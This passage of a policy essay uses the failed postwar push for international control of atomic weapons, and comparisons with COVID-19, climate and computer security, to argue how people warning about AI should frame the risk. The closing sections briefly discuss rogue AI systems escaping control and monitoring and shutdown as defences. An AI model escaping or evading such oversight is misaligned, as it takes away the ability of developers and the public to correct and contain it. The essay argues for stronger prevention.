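General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, disputed the claim about secrecy. He thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, while many scientists expected other countries to build one in about five. David Lilienthal, who became the first chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, had a different objection. He came to believe that frightened people would reason poorly about the subject, and wanted them to hear more about the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

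The scientists were right about the secret, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They also won an important argument at home in 1946, when Congress created a civilian commission after rejecting a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research. But the law that created the commission also imposed severe secrecy and cut off cooperation even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Many members of Congress evidently still believed there was a secret worth keeping.

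In August 1945 Gallup asked Americans whether the new United Nations Security Council should control the secret of the atomic bomb. Only 14 per cent said yes, and 73 per cent wanted the United States to keep it. Paul Boyer's history of American reactions to the bomb, *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), cites polls in which the share of people who thought its development was a good thing fell from 69 per cent in September 1945 to 55 per cent in October 1947. People became more uneasy about the bomb, but that did not necessarily mean they supported giving up control of it.

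*American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948), by Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart, discusses surveys from the summer of 1946. Many people saw a real danger of an atomic attack on the United States, but far fewer said they worried about it much. Some trusted the authorities to deal with the problem or find a defence, and others saw no point in worrying about something they couldn't control. The second answer is close to fatalism, but we can't tell from the surveys whether the scientists caused it, because anyone who had seen photographs of Hiroshima might have felt the same.

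### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The American government did propose international control. In March 1946, a committee led by Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, suggested that an international authority should own uranium mines and run all dangerous atomic plants. The committee did not claim that this would make cheating impossible, but even partial success would be useful because it would give other countries time to respond. If a country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and others would have perhaps a year before it had bombs.

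President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. When Baruch did so in June 1946, he added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy atomic weapons before arranging controls, and it refused to give up the veto.

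Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some. In the earlier assurance game's terms, showing restraint alone would have been disastrous, so each side needed to be almost certain that the other would show restraint too, and neither was. The Soviet Union had spies in the American project and was already working hard on a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks.

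At the end of December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet agreement. The United States had 9 atomic bombs that year and about 300 by 1950.

Boyer thinks the scientists' campaign contributed to this outcome. In his account, they frightened people to win support for international control, but when control failed the fear remained, and it prepared Americans to accept nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism instead. The campaign could have had this effect because a country with no defence against the bomb can seek a treaty, but it can also build enough bombs to deter an attack. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie largely accepted the scientists' account of the bomb and argued that the United States should above all guarantee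 that it could retaliate.

Boyer's evidence shows that fear was widespread and that people with different aims appealed to it, but not how many fewer bombs the United States would have built if the scientists had been more reassuring. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before most of the scientists' campaign, and the American stockpile grew fastest after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Berlin blockade of 1948. These events probably mattered far more than anything Urey wrote in a magazine. Fear seems to have made the build-up easier to accept rather than caused it.

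For AI, the case is a warning against relying on fear to produce a particular policy. The scientists were well informed, mostly sincere and right about how long the secret would last, and they had a plan. They still couldn't control what people concluded from what they said. Someone who says today that containment is bound to fail may want a treaty, but a government could conclude instead that it needs to get the most powerful AI system first.

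### Plans, partial success and rivals

The four cases differ in ways that might explain why prevention held up better in some than in others:

| Case | Was there a plan? | Was partial success useful? | Could rivals gain from others' restraint? | What happened to prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Usually, but the British plan was mostly for coping | Yes, slower spread saved lives | Very little | Australia strengthened it; Britain had neglected it |
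| Climate | Yes | Yes, each tonne of emissions avoided helps | Yes, to some extent | Policies became stronger, but emissions still rose |
| Computer security | Yes | Yes, fewer and smaller breaches | Very little | Total security spending rose; voluntary sharing did not reliably improve |
| Atomic weapons | Yes, but it needed Soviet agreement | Yes, as warning time, though the scientists stressed all-or-nothing choices | Yes, enormously | International control failed and stockpiles grew |

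Having a plan was not enough. The atomic scientists had one and failed, and the British government's plan paid too little attention to prevention. Whether people could carry out the plan alone seems to have mattered more. A federal agency could introduce better logins without asking a hostile government to do the same, and Australia could close its borders whatever other countries did, but the Baruch Plan could not work without the Soviet Union's agreement.

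Partial success gives people a reason to continue after they accept that some failures will happen. Computer security experts measure how many intruders get in, how far they get and how long they stay, so a defender can improve without being perfect. The Emergency Committee said that any atomic war would destroy civilisation. This may have been true of a large nuclear war, but it left people with little to do except support a treaty they couldn't negotiate themselves.

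The incentive to exploit a rival's restraint probably explains most of the difference between the atomic case and the others. A hospital gains no power over another whose staff wash their hands more carefully, but a country that stops building bombs may become vulnerable to one that doesn't. Climate policy lies in between, because a country that keeps burning cheap coal takes some business from competitors that don't, but rarely gains the power to threaten their existence.

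Different parts of the work on rogue AI resemble different cases. Work on monitoring, permissions and shutdown resembles computer security, since a developer can do it alone and every escape it prevents is useful. Slowing down the most advanced systems is more like controlling the atomic bomb, at least for governments that expect AI to determine who wins a war. If these comparisons hold, conceding that some AIs will escape is unlikely to do much harm to the security work but could well harm efforts to slow development. A speaker who wants a treaty might therefore do better to stress the value of preventing each escape, as climate negotiators do with each tonne of carbon, than to repeat that there is no defence.

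Four chosen cases can't establish a rule, however. Even if each of the three features were a simple yes or no, they could combine in eight ways, which is more than four cases can cover. The features are also matters of judgement, and anyone who knows how the cases ended may unconsciously adjust those judgements to fit. Money would explain some of the pattern just as well, since companies could profit by selling security software and solar panels, but nobody could make a comparable profit from international control of uranium. The four cases are also a poor sample because they are all famous, and historians would have much less to write about a case in which an expert admitted that prevention would fail and everyone quietly gave up.
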